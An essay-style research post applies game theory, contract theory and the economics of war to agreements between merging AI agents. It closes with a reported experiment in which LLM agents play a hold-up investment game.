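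Most of the assumptions behind renegotiation programs are unnecessary after a complete merger. Only one agent is left, so nobody can respond to an offer by bargaining harder, and there is no second program to verify. The merged agent can also choose between improvements by itself. For example, Bill could get the pen in exchange for the toy, which is worth 4 to him and 1 to Jack. Bill would gain 6, and Jack would be no worse off. Bill and Jack might argue over whether Bill should trade the toy or the knife for the pen. A merged agent that weights Bill's gains by 5 and Jack's by 12 would score the toy swap at 30 and the knife swap at 32, so it would prefer the knife swap.

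But a rule that allows only joint gains would treat the mistake as the new default. Correcting the record would give Bill the pen and restore the gains of 12 and 5 they had agreed on, but the rule forbids this because Jack would lose 1. After the knife swap, their gains are 6 and 7, so Jack still profits from a clerical error. The founding agents would have to decide in advance whether the merged agent should correct mistakes completely, even if whoever benefited from them loses, or only as far as both sides gain.

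Stored copies don't help if they contain the same error. They may not help with surprises either. If there turn out to be no souls to save, the believer's stored function ranks all remaining options equally, so the rule would count giving everything to B's goal as an improvement. The believer's willingness to accept a substitute came from its judgement and was never part of the stored function.

To preserve that judgement, the founding agents could store complete copies of themselves that the merged agent could wake and consult when its concepts broke down. But copies with the power to approve changes could also refuse them. Jack's copy might reject the knife swap, which would gain him only 1, and hold out for a better trade. The merged agent would then need a rule for how to act while the copies disagreed, and each copy would have reason to bargain over that rule too.

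## When can one side force new terms?

Jack's copy could hold out for a better trade only because the merged agent needed its consent. A founding agent that can still leave or do damage can reopen the compromise without anyone's consent. It can demand a larger share and threaten to use whatever power it has kept.

Several kinds of merger leave somebody able to force new terms. In a partial merger, the founding agents keep some of their resources. In a staged merger, they hand over their resources gradually, and one may do so faster than the other. A merger can also bind them unevenly, for example if agent A has shut down permanently while agent B or its owners can still cut off the merged agent's electricity.

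### Why a stronger party cannot promise restraint

Political scientists have studied this problem in war. War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that rational states may still fight because of a commitment problem, where both can see such a settlement but one of them would have a reason to break it later.

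Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a version that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose two states divide a territory that yields the same income every year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of that income, and the winner would take the rest. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.3 this year and 0.7 from next year on.

If they fight now, the declining state can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the income and the rising state 0.24. Both would do better with a permanent 60/40 split in the declining state's favour. But next year the rising state could expect 0.56 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 0.4, and the declining state would be left with at most 0.44. Even if the rising state gave up all of this year's income, the declining state would rather fight now if it valued next year's income at more than 0.79 of this year's.

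Both states understand each other's strength and motives. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because of the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. The rising state would gladly bind itself to the 60/40 split to avoid a war it will probably lose, but it has no way to do so.

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down in this way if one side's power grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Here the rising state's prospects in a war grow by 0.32, from 0.24 to 0.56, while peace saves only 0.2.

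In a merger, the agents themselves cause the shift in power, because the resources they bargain over are also their means of defence. States face this problem when they bargain over strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns couldn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more.

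Concessions don't always lead to war, though. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which one state repeatedly demands territory and grows stronger with each gain. If small transfers have only small effects on the odds of winning, the states never fight, because each demand is just small enough for the other state to accept.

Suppose each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, both value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, and a war would cost the threatened state two years' income from the whole territory. Starting from an even split, the other state can take another 2% of the territory every year for fifteen years. The threatened state then holds 20%, and it gives up the rest because a war would cost it as much as it could hope to win. Overall, it does no better than if it had fought at the start. Handing over resources in small steps may therefore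 keep a merger from breaking down without protecting an agent whose counterpart can keep raising its demands.

Commitment problems get worse the faster power shifts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI. AI agents whose relative strength was changing quickly would have a similar reason to fight early. A full merger would remove that reason because there would no longer be separate parties to grow stronger or weaker.

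### Agreements that either side can leave

When outside options change less drastically, the parties can save an agreement by adjusting it. Economists have studied how best to do this in models where people share risks but no court enforces their promises. For example, villagers may help one another after bad harvests, but those with a good harvest can keep it and stop taking part.

*Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) gives an example with the same square-root utilities as A and B. Each year, chance gives one of two people the entire harvest and the other nothing. If they always shared equally, each would get a utility of 0.707 a year, compared with an average of 0.5 alone. But whoever has the harvest could keep it all, for a utility of 1 that year, and never share again. If both value each year half as much as the year before, keeping the harvest gives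 a total utility of 1.5 and sharing gives 1.41, so equal sharing breaks down. Equal sharing would last if they valued each year at least 0.59 times as much as the year before.

The less patient pair can still do better than living alone if the lucky one keeps more than half. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, finds that people who are patient enough end up sharing risk fully under the best agreement they can sustain, while less patient people never do.

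Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, give a rule for the best sustainable agreement between two households. As long as both want to stay, they divide what they have by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities with constant weights. If one would do better by leaving, its relative weight rises just enough to make staying as good as leaving. The new weights then apply until one of them wants to leave again.

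The increase lasts because returns diminish, so giving a household a little more in every later year hurts the other household less than giving it a lot more in one year. Under a simpler scheme that ignores the past, the weights would return to their original values whenever possible, but the households would share less risk.

Suppose A and B merge only partially and divide one unit of resource every year. They start from the usual compromise, with utilities of 0.786 for A and 0.618 for B. B then unexpectedly finds a way to secure a utility of 0.7 a year alone, so the agreement raises B to 0.7 and A falls to 0.714. B keeps its 0.7 even if this opportunity later disappears. But if A then finds a way to secure 0.75 alone, A rises to 0.75 and B falls to 0.661. The weights can move in either direction because each side has kept some means of leaving.

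These adjustments don't require a full record of the past. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) solves a wide class of such problems by adding one running variable that summarises past commitments. In a merged agent, the weights could play this role. When B threatens to leave, the merged agent increases B's weight and then needs to remember only the new weight.

However, the method fails if the frontier has straight sections, as Cole and Kubler (2011) point out in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*. The AIs that wanted paperclips and thumbtacks had this problem, since equal weights fitted every possible split between them. Cole and Kubler solve this by holding a lottery between the ends of the straight section and also recording the result.

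A household that leaves a risk-sharing agreement must bear its own risks from then on, but once it has left, both sides may want to drop this punishment, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Ligon and colleagues replace it with a return to sharing on the worst terms that the household that left would accept. The other household then gets the best terms it could hope for, so it has no reason to soften them. When there are no outside penalties for leaving, this makes the agreement weakly renegotiation-proof.

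They also tested their model on data from three Indian villages. It explained how a household's consumption responds to changes in its income, and did so better than a model of full risk-sharing or one that did not account for the past. So people seem to adjust their agreements roughly as the rule requires, though the model predicted too much consumption for wealthier households.

### When only one side can leave

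Under this rule, if a merger removes both sides' outside options, neither side can ever do better by leaving, so the weights stay where the founding agents set them. If it removes only one side's option, the weights can move only towards the side that can still leave.

Kocherlakota describes the same pattern when one of two people can commit to an agreement and the other can't. The promised utility of the person who is free to leave never falls. It stays constant if it is already high enough that they will never want to leave, and otherwise it rises until it is. Under the rule, a brief rise in B's outside option can therefore leave A's goal permanently worse served.

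Suppose A has handed over everything and shut down. B has also contributed its resources, but it kept control of the machines on which the merged agent runs. B could shut down the merged agent and seize the resource. Doing so would destroy 44% of the resource and leave B with 56%, which is worth 0.75 to B, while nothing would go toward A's goal.

The present compromise gives B a utility of only 0.618, so B would rather leave than accept it. The smallest change that keeps B from leaving raises its utility to 0.75, which leaves A with √(1 − 0.75²), or about 0.661. A's weight falls from 0.56 to about 0.47, and B's rises from 0.44 to about 0.53.

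B would prefer to bargain from scratch, with (0, 0.75) as the disagreement point. The Nash solution then maximises uA(uB − 0.75), which gives the equation

2uB² − 0.75uB − 1 = 0

and so uB ≈ 0.919 and uA ≈ 0.394. The table compares these outcomes with two others and gives each one's score under the merged agent's original formula, 0.56uA + 0.44uB.

| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility | A's share of the resource | Merged agent's score |
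|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original compromise | 0.786 | 0.618 | 62% | 0.71 |
| Smallest change that keeps B in | 0.661 | 0.750 | 44% | 0.70 |
| New Nash bargain from (0, 0.75) | 0.394 | 0.919 | 16% | 0.63 |
| B gets everything | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.44 |
| B leaves | 0 | 0.750 | 0% | 0.33 |

Which of these happens depends partly on what the merged agent does while the two sides argue. If it carries on as before, B gains nothing from delay and can only threaten to leave. An offer worth 0.75 is enough to keep B from leaving. B's option to leave then sets a minimum on what B receives, as the breakaway groups do in Ray and Vohra's model. The Nash solution gave B at most 0.707 under the four defaults considered earlier, so a minimum of 0.75 would lead to the same result under all four.

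The new Nash bargain is more likely if the talks could collapse and B would then leave. A's goal would lose everything in a collapse and B would lose much less, so B can get most of the gain from staying together.

The outcome also depends on who bargains for A. A no longer exists, so B bargains with the merged agent, which cares about B's goal as well as A's. If B demands the whole resource and threatens to leave otherwise, the merged agent scores 0.44 by giving in and 0.33 by refusing, so it gives in. B can therefore very easily exploit a merged agent that maximises its formula each time it faces a threat.

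The founding agents can prevent this by writing the rule of smallest change into the program. The merged agent would then offer B what B could get by leaving, perhaps with a tiny bonus, and refuse any further demand. B can't do better by carrying out its threat, and continued pressure won't raise the offer. This protects A only if B can't rewrite the program, and B may be able to because it controls the machines.

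B may benefit from such a rule too. Suppose B will be able to secure 0.9 after the merger instead of 0.75. A new Nash bargain would leave A with about 0.25, less than the 0.3 that A could have had alone. A foresees this and refuses to merge, so B, which can secure nothing alone, ends up with nothing. With the rule, A would keep 0.436 and agree to merge. This is the commitment problem again, because without the rule B can't promise not to use its stronger position after the merger.

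### Groups of three or more

With three or more agents, some can act together against the others. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies groups whose members can remove one another. A coalition that removes somebody may then remove one of its own members, so its members have to consider whether it would be self-enforcing, meaning that no part of it would later remove the rest.

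Take three agents that hold 4, 3 and 2 units of power, and suppose that any group with more than half of the total can remove the others and divide their resources. Any two of the agents could remove the third, but the stronger of the remaining two would then have more than half and could remove the weaker. Whichever agent would be weaker afterwards therefore refuses to take part, and all three survive.

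If a fourth agent with 8 units joins, it is stronger than any two of the others combined, so any agent that helped it remove a rival would be removed next. The other three have 9 units between them, enough to remove the newcomer, and they can trust one another afterwards for the reason just given, so they remove the strongest agent.

The weakest of the original three agents is safe only because the other two can't trust each other, and a merger could change that. If the agents with 4 and 3 units merged through secure joint construction, neither would still exist to remove the other. Their successor would have 7 units against 2 and could do as it liked with the third agent. A full merger solves the commitment problem for its participants, but it may also make it much safer for them to exclude another agent. The agents with 3 and 2 units could also merge against the strongest, so each of the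 three would have reason to find a partner quickly.

Risk-sharing agreements have a similar weakness. Bold objects in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that earlier models let a whole group coordinate but assume that the people who leave it cannot. She looks for the best agreement that survives departures by subgroups. Under such an agreement, the amount a person tempted to leave receives depends on the current incomes of others who are also tempted, as well as on the past. In a coalition of founding agents, B's weight might therefore have to rise because C has become a more useful partner to leave with, even if B could do no more alone than before.

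### Handing over at the same moment

Founding agents might keep one side from forcing new terms by giving up all their outside options at the same time, so that no agent has a period of greater strength to exploit. The handover itself is difficult, because an agent that acts a moment before the other could gain a lasting advantage.

Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may be unable to keep the peace. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

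Suppose that during the handover, whichever of A and B struck first could secure a utility of 0.75 and leave the other with nothing. Each would need at least 56% of the resource to refrain from striking, or 112% between them, so no division could satisfy both. In Fearon's model, this happens when the advantage of striking first is larger than the combined costs of war. He doubts that the advantage has often been that large between states, but two agents dismantling their defences might be unusually vulnerable.

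Two merging agents could take turns handing over small amounts of their resources to the successor, which would reduce the danger that one of them forces new terms on the other. If the agents start out equally strong and strength depends only on resources, the successor becomes stronger than either of them once each has handed over more than a third of its resources. Once each has handed over more than half, the successor is stronger than both combined. It can then enforce the rest of the handover, so the agents need to trust each other only until that point.

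The agents could also remove the incentive to keep something back by having the successor count whatever an agent keeps as part of that agent's share. If B was due 38% of the total and kept 10%, the successor would spend only 28% on B's goal. This works only if the successor knows what B has kept and B can't use it as a weapon.

Some resources can't be divided into small amounts. A single password might control all of an agent's computers, much as one mountain pass can decide a war. In Powell's version of the strategic territory model, if war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, a transfer is sure to cause a war between patient states only if it changes the probability of winning by at least d/(1 − d). That is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth and 11 if it destroys a tenth. Transferring all of an agent's computers could easily change the probability by more than that.

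Even divisible resources may move at different speeds. An agent can transfer money in seconds, but handing over a factory whose staff answer to its owners may take months. If the agents are far apart, each will also have to act before it can confirm that the other has acted. A trustee could hold both sides' resources until everything had arrived, but it would have to be strong enough to protect them and honest enough to hand them over afterward.

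The founding agents could each keep enough to defend themselves instead of handing over everything. But they would have to maintain those defences indefinitely. Powell notes that states may prefer to fight if deterring an attack forever uses up more resources than trying to eliminate the threat once.

Hidden reserves are harder to handle, because the rule of smallest change rewards them. If B secretly kept enough to secure a utility of 0.75 and revealed this after A had shut down, the merged agent would raise B's utility from 0.618 to 0.75 to stop B from leaving. The founding agents could instead tell their successor never to make concessions to an agent that had cheated. That would discourage B from hiding reserves, but if B hid them anyway and left, A's goal would get nothing.

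## Do contracts that survive renegotiation work for merged agents?

Founding agents can expect somebody to press for new terms after they merge, so they might try to write an agreement that survives renegotiation. Firms have a similar problem when one of them has to spend money on a deal before they agree on a price, and economists have been designing contracts for this situation since the 1980s. These contracts rely on a court, unlike the villagers' risk-sharing agreements, which last only while everyone prefers to stay.

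A court can enforce only what it can check. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, point out that parties often can't describe every relevant circumstance in enough detail for a court to verify later which one occurred, so their contract is incomplete. They can include a procedure for revising the terms as they learn more, but their ability to cancel the whole contract by mutual agreement limits what the procedure can achieve.

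### How hold-up works

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a simple case in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, and they also had AI agents play it. A seller can adapt a unit to one buyer's needs at a cost of 8. This raises the unit's value to the buyer from 10 to 22, a net gain of 4, and nobody else wants the unit either way. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted it but a court can't, so the contract can't promise a higher price for an adapted unit.

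Without a contract, the buyer names a price after the seller has decided whether to adapt. It can offer 1 for an adapted unit, and the seller will accept because it has already spent the 8 and would get nothing by refusing. The seller then loses 7. It would have received the same offer for an unadapted unit and made a profit of 1, so a seller who foresees this doesn't adapt. This is hold-up, in which the buyer takes the gains from the seller's investment by setting the terms after the cost is sunk.

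Suppose instead that the buyer has an option to buy at 15, and no sale can take place if it declines. It will pay 15 for a unit worth 22 but not for one worth 10. The seller now earns 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise, so it adapts.

The option no longer protects the seller if the buyer is allowed to let it lapse and then make its own offer. Once the seller has spent the 8, the buyer declines to pay 15 and offers 1, the same offer it would have made without a contract.

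| Terms | Seller's profit if it adapts | Seller's profit if it doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −7 | 1 | No adaptation |
| Option to buy at 15, otherwise no sale | 7 | 0 | Adaptation |
| Option to buy at 15, otherwise the buyer names a price | −7 | 1 | No adaptation |
| Compulsory sale at 15 | 7 | 15 | The buyer refuses to sign |

The compulsory sale fails for a different reason. The seller gets 15 whether or not it adapts the unit, so it would save the 8 that adapting costs, and the buyer would pay 15 for a unit worth 10. The option price matters too. At 9, for example, the buyer would buy even an unadapted unit, so the seller would have no reason to adapt it.

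### Options for the investor

In *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) give the seller the option to deliver. The contract sets one payment for delivery and another for no delivery. In Moore and Hart's model, a court can't tell who is to blame if a sale falls through, but Nöldeke and Schmidt assume that it can at least verify whether the seller delivered.

A right to deliver at a fixed price protects a seller whose investment lowers its own costs. Suppose the unit is always worth 22 to the buyer. It costs the seller 14 to make, or 4 if the seller first spends 8 on better equipment. Without a contract, a buyer who names the price would offer just enough to cover the cost of production, so the seller would not recover the 8. With a right to deliver for 15, the seller earns 1 without the equipment and 3 with it. If the buyer tries to negotiate a lower price, the seller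 delivers anyway and collects 15.

The contract also works when both sides want to change it. Suppose the seller has bought the equipment, and the buyer then finds that the unit is worth only 2 to it. Both would gain by cancelling. But the seller could make 11 by delivering, so the buyer must pay it at least that much to cancel. The buyer will do so, since it would otherwise spend 15 on something worth 2. The seller's right to deliver is the disagreement point for the new talks, so the seller gets its return on the equipment without making anything.

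Nöldeke and Schmidt take the way the parties bargain as given, so the contract doesn't have to control the bargaining. However, the contract wouldn't help in the adaptation example, because a seller with the right to deliver for 15 would deliver an unadapted unit.

### Going to court

An ordinary contract for a fixed quantity at a fixed price can also protect an investment, depending on which remedy a court applies when a party breaches the contract. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, compare two remedies. Under specific performance, the court orders the parties to do what the contract says. Under expectation damages, a party may break the contract if it pays the other the profit that performance would have brought. Either remedy determines what each side gets if renegotiation fails.

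For example, a seller can pay 6 for a machine that saves it 1 on every unit it makes. The buyer will need either 4 units or 12, with equal probability, so the machine will save 8 on average and is worth buying. If the parties have no contract and split the gains from trade equally, the seller receives only half the savings, 4 on average, and doesn't buy the machine.

Now suppose that they have a contract for 8 units, backed by specific performance. If the buyer needs only 4, the seller can still insist on making 8, so the machine improves the seller's fallback by 8. The two will agree to make just 4 units and share what they save by not making the rest. The machine reduces that saving by 4, and the seller bears half of the reduction, so the seller's return on the machine is 8 minus 2, or 6, although the machine saves only 4. If the buyer needs 12, the seller's return is 8 plus half of the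 savings on the additional 4 units, or 10, although the machine saves 12. On average the seller receives 8, which is what the machine is worth, so it buys the machine.

Edlin and Reichelstein call the excess return in the first case a breach subsidy and the shortfall in the second case a holdup tax. The parties choose the contracted quantity so that the two cancel out.

The contract influences the talks only if at least one side would gain by suing to enforce it. Otherwise both can ignore it, and hold-up returns. Edlin and Reichelstein avoid this by setting a price at which the seller always profits from enforcing the contract. A payment at signing can compensate the buyer for the high price.

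To enforce specific performance, a court only needs to observe deliveries and payments, but to calculate expectation damages, it has to estimate the victim's costs or how much the victim values the goods. Under some conditions, specific performance can also encourage both sides to invest efficiently, which expectation damages generally can't do because the party that breaks the contract gets no breach subsidy.

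### Controlling the talks

In 1994 Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey proposed contracts that shape the renegotiation. The contract fixes a default trade and gives one side all the bargaining power, for instance by making the other side pay for every day of delay. In the machine example, suppose the contracted quantity is 8 and the buyer has all the bargaining power. The seller then gets what it would have earned by making 8 units, so the machine is worth 8 to the seller however many units the buyer needs. The buyer keeps all the remaining gains, including the full return on any investment that makes the goods more useful to the buyer.

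Edlin and Reichelstein doubt that parties can always commit to such a procedure. Their own contract works even if the two sides share the gains from renegotiation.

In 1999, Eric Maskin and John Moore studied a more general kind of contract, in which both sides report what has happened and every possible pair of reports has a specified outcome. If renegotiation were impossible, the contract could keep both sides honest by banning the sale whenever their reports conflicted. But two parties who can renegotiate won't leave a unit worth 22 unsold. Maskin and Moore therefore evaluate each outcome by what the parties would renegotiate it into, so a penalty deters lying only if the liar is still worse off after the new deal.

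The parties can also make promises to a third party. Suppose the buyer in the adaptation example promises to pay a bank 20 if it lets its option lapse. Letting the option lapse to pay 1 instead of 15 would then save the buyer 14 but cost it 20. However, the bank receives nothing if the buyer exercises the option, so it should be willing to cancel the promise for a payment of 1. Dewatripont showed in 1988 that a contract with a third party can still have some effect if one side has private information when they renegotiate. If the bank didn't know how much the buyer would save, it might ask for too much to cancel the promise, and the two might fail to agree.

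### When the investment benefits the other party

The equipment and the machine are what Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call selfish investments, because they lower the seller's own costs. The adaptation is a cooperative investment, because it makes the unit more valuable to the buyer. Hausch and Che find that if the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, a contract has no value for cooperative investments, and the parties might as well bargain afterwards without one.

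The adaptation example shows why reports don't help. Suppose the contract requires the seller and the buyer to report whether the seller adapted the unit, and sets a higher price if both say yes than if both say no. If the seller adapted the unit and the buyer lies, the seller says yes and the buyer says no. They give the same reports if the seller didn't adapt it and lies. The court sees the same reports in both cases, so it must impose the same outcome.

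This outcome has to give the seller at least the higher price for an adapted unit, to deter the buyer from lying, and at most the lower price for an unadapted one, to deter the seller from lying. So the reward for adapting, the difference between the two prices, can't exceed the extra amount the seller gets under this outcome when the unit is adapted. If the outcome is a sale at a fixed price, that extra amount is zero. If the outcome is no sale, the parties will renegotiate, and assuming they split the value equally, the seller gets 11 for an adapted unit and 5 for an unadapted one. The extra 6 is what the seller would have gained from adapting without any contract, and it doesn't cover the cost of 8.

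Buzard and Watson (2009), in *Contract, Renegotiation, and Hold Up*, argue that such models exaggerate the problem because they treat the sale as something the court carries out, whereas in practice one of the parties has to deliver, collect or install the goods. If one party invests and the other carries out the trade, a contract can lead to efficient cooperative investment despite renegotiation. If the same party does both, a contract generally can't.

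The buyer's option at 15 can work in Buzard and Watson's setting because the trade can happen at only one moment. The parties can renegotiate before that moment but not after. If the buyer of an adapted unit demands a lower price, the seller can refuse, knowing that the buyer would rather pay 15 for something worth 22 than lose it forever. The renegotiable option failed in the earlier example because the buyer could let it lapse and still get the unit.

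Courts could also award reliance damages, which refund what the victim of a breach has spent. *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments* (1999) finds that these lead to efficient cooperative investment if the parties can renegotiate. But a court would have to verify how much the seller spent on adapting the unit, which may be as hard as verifying the adaptation itself.

### Is giving up independence a cooperative investment?

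When agent A merges with agent B, it gives up the 0.3 it could have secured alone. If A handed over its resources before the two had agreed on the weights, and B could then set the terms, B would offer A's goal almost no weight and A couldn't refuse. A would foresee this and keep its resources, like the seller who doesn't adapt.

The handover resembles a cooperative investment because A's resources can now serve B's goal. But A is worse off than the seller in one respect, because handing over its resources destroys its fallback. If the sale falls through, the seller has lost only the 8 it spent on an adaptation. Edlin and Hermalin, in *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, find that option contracts work when an investment strengthens the investor's bargaining position by more than the investor loses to hold-up, but a handover weakens A's position.

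Itoh and Morita consider investments that reduce what the parties would have without trading, which they say earlier theory largely ignored. In their model of repeated dealings, such investments make a fixed-price contract useful even when the investment is cooperative. The contract makes a sale at the fixed price the default instead of no trade, so investing no longer weakens the investor's position. The equivalent for A would be to make the agreed compromise the default before handing anything over. Losing its outside option would then not affect later talks.

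Hausch and Che's negative result also depends on a court being unable to verify the investment. Much of a handover is easy to verify, such as money arriving in an account or computers coming under the merged agent's control. A contract can reward these contributions directly, for example by giving A's goal its agreed weight only once the resources have arrived. The negative result applies to contributions that nobody can measure, such as A's advice on how to run its factories. A might hold back its best advice if it expected B to reopen the terms.

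Secure joint construction solves most of this problem because the founding agents agree on the successor's program before they give anything up. B could exploit A's handover only if B kept some power outside the merged agent.

### What these contracts need

All the designs require parties that are still separate, an enforcer outside the agreement, and a default outcome that can still be carried out. The table applies these requirements to mergers. It also includes a right to separate, which would let a founding agent leave and take resources with it.

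| Design | Who must still be able to act | What the enforcer does | Default outcome | Staged merger | Full merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option contract | The option's holder | Makes the other side pay on delivery | The holder delivers or declines | Works | Fails |
| Breach remedy | A party willing to sue | Orders performance or damages | Performance or compensation | Works | Fails |
| Default trade with one side controlling the talks | Both sides | Enforces the trade and the charges for delay | The contracted trade | Works if the agents can't evade the procedure | Fails |
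| Reports from both sides | Both sides | Imposes an outcome for each pair of reports | That outcome | Adds little for cooperative investments | Fails |
| Promise to a third party | Whoever made the promise, and the third party | Collects the payment | The payment | Works if a release is hard to negotiate | Can last, but no founding agent can use it |
| Right to separate | The agent that may leave | Returns its resources | The agent goes on alone | Works | Fails |

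Most of the designs fail after a full merger because there are no longer separate parties. Agent A no longer exists to exercise an option, sue or report a lie. The merged agent may still have a default outcome, since it can carry on with the present compromise, but no one is left to use that default in a negotiation.

The founding agents may not need these contracts. The contracts encourage investment by protecting it from later renegotiation, and the founding agents have nothing more to invest once the merger is complete. However, they lose a way to correct a bad compromise, unless they wrote one into the merged agent's program.

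A promise to a third party is a partial exception, because the third party survives the merger. For instance, the founding agents might put a trustee in charge of the merged agent's power supply, with instructions to cut the power if anybody changed the agent's weights. The merged agent doesn't want to change them, so the trustee would mainly protect against outsiders. But if B's owners bribed the trustee, nobody would be left to object on A's behalf.

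During a staged merger, the founding agents still exist and hold part of their resources, so most of the designs can work. Suppose A and B hand over their resources in ten equal rounds, and the successor immediately and irrevocably commits 62% of each round's combined resources to A's goal and 38% to B's. If B demanded better terms halfway through, A's goal would already have 31% of the total, B's would have 19%, and each agent would still hold half of its original resources. An enforcer could order B to deliver its next instalment and would only need to check what had arrived.

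An option would suit a contribution that only one agent can make. For example, A might have the right to hand over a factory in return for an extra 2% of the resource. A could then safely spend money preparing the factory for transfer, because B couldn't reduce the payment afterwards.

Finding an enforcer may be harder than writing the contract. In Buzard and Watson's model, the enforcer has no interests and does whatever the contract specifies. A human court is unlikely to have much power over agents far more capable than people. The half-built successor could enforce the contract once it was stronger than either founding agent, but until then the founding agents would need to use a trustee or merge in very small instalments.

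An outside enforcer could also help when a merger binds the founding agents unevenly. In the earlier example, A had shut down while B still controlled the machines, and the merged agent gave in when B demanded the whole resource. Suppose a court could order B to keep the machines running on the original terms. The merged agent would then score 0.71 by refusing and going to court but only 0.44 by giving in, so it would refuse. Because the merged agent and B are separate parties and the original compromise can still be carried out, A's goal would be protected even though A no longer exists.

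### What would a right to separate cost?

A right to separate preserves the outside option of a founding agent, A. But a clause granting that right is useless to A unless A, or a copy of it, continues in some form and the merged agent keeps enough resources in a condition in which it could return them. The merged agent's program must also tell it to return them when asked, because it would otherwise refuse whenever keeping them scored higher by its own objective.

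To hold an idle reserve for A, the merged agent would have to set aside 9% of the joint resource, the amount that gives A a utility of 0.3. Dividing the remaining 91% in the agreed proportions would reduce A's utility from 0.786 to about 0.75 and B's from 0.618 to about 0.59. Each would lose nearly 5% of its utility every year the reserve stood idle. B would benefit from the reserve only if A would otherwise refuse to merge.

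The advance payment described earlier gives A the same disagreement point without leaving anything idle. A right to separate therefore makes more sense when the merged agent can't serve A's goal in advance, or when A mainly worries that the merged agent will misinterpret that goal later. If the 9% has already been spent, a separate agent can't use it to try again.

The merged agent could also use the reserve, A's old computers, as long as they could still be detached. It would then give up whatever it could have gained by rebuilding or combining them. But the computers might be badly outdated by the time A left, and might no longer secure A anything like 0.3. The founding agents would have to decide whether the right covered particular machines or a fixed share of what the merged agent owned.

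A right to leave at any moment also creates a new opportunity for hold-up. If the merged agent built a project around A's computers, A could wait until the project depended on them and then threaten to leave. The merged agent would have to make concessions or avoid such projects.

A notice period reduces this danger. *Contracting on Time*, a paper on how contract length affects hold-up, describes a perpetual contract that either side can end by giving notice. The contract encourages efficient investment and is renegotiation-proof, and the notice period protects an investment for a known length of time. In a merger, the notice period would also give the merged agent time to replace what the departing agent would take.

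A notice period also makes a founding agent less able to exploit a new outside option. Suppose A finds that it could get a utility of 0.9 a year alone, compared with 0.786 under the compromise, and that it values each year at 0.9 of the year before. If A could leave at once, the merged agent would have to raise A's utility to 0.9 to keep it, which would leave B with 0.44. With five years' notice, A would have to wait for the better outcome, so an immediate increase to about 0.85 would be enough, and B would keep 0.52. If the opportunity lasted only three years, it would end before A could leave, and the merged agent wouldn't have to offer A any increase.

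The same delay would apply if A wanted to leave because the merged agent was neglecting A's goal. With five years' notice, A would have to put up with five more years of neglect, and the merged agent might use up or damage the resources it was supposed to return. The founding agents could allow A to leave sooner if the merged agent broke the agreement, but somebody outside the merged agent would have to judge whether it had.

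## How do present AI agents treat agreements they could reopen?

No merged agent exists yet, so nobody has studied how one treats the terms of its merger. But researchers have begun to give contracts to separate AI agents, and the results give some evidence about how founding agents might behave before a merger. These agents are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and take their goals from written instructions.

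### An option the buyer can walk away from

Yao and colleagues ran the most direct test of renegotiation in October 2026. In their hold-up game, a seller can spend 8 to raise a unit's value to the buyer from 10 to 22. The players were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers told each agent the rules and which firm it acted for, and instructed it to maximise that firm's profit. The agents saw each other's moves but not each other's reasoning, and they never met again.

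The experiment covered 96 business scenarios, such as adapting a water treatment unit to fit the walls of an aquarium's tanks. The agents played each scenario under five sets of terms and in three pairings (Claude selling to GPT, GPT selling to Claude, and GPT selling to GPT), for a total of 1,440 games. Four of the five sets of terms came from an earlier experiment with 960 people, reported in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011). The table shows how often the seller invested.

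| Terms | Theory predicts | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No investment | 41.5% | 0% |
| No contract, but 15 mentioned as a common price | No investment | Not tested | 0% |
| Compulsory sale at 15 | No investment | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option to buy at 15, otherwise no sale | Investment | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option to buy at 15, otherwise the buyer names a price | No investment | 67.2% | 0% |

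The AI sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games in which the option ruled out renegotiation, and in none of the 288 in which the buyer could let the option lapse and make its own offer. In one game that allowed the buyer to do this, Claude declined to adapt because "the buyer gains more by declining the option and offering about 0". GPT, the buyer, then let the option lapse and bought the unadapted unit for 1.

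The games couldn't show how buyers would treat a seller that had adapted the unit under the renegotiable option, because no seller did so. Yao and colleagues therefore told a separate set of buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the unit. None of these buyers used the renegotiable option. With or without a contract, they all offered 0 or 1 for a unit worth 22, so the sellers had been right to expect nothing for their investment.

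### Why did people invest?

People invested in 43 of 64 pairs with the renegotiable option, compared with 22 of 53 without a contract. Some people might invest in either case because a buyer who cares about the other side's payoff would share the gains. But Hoppe and Schmitz argue that the usual models of such concern predict the same investment with or without the option, since the buyer is free to set the price either way.

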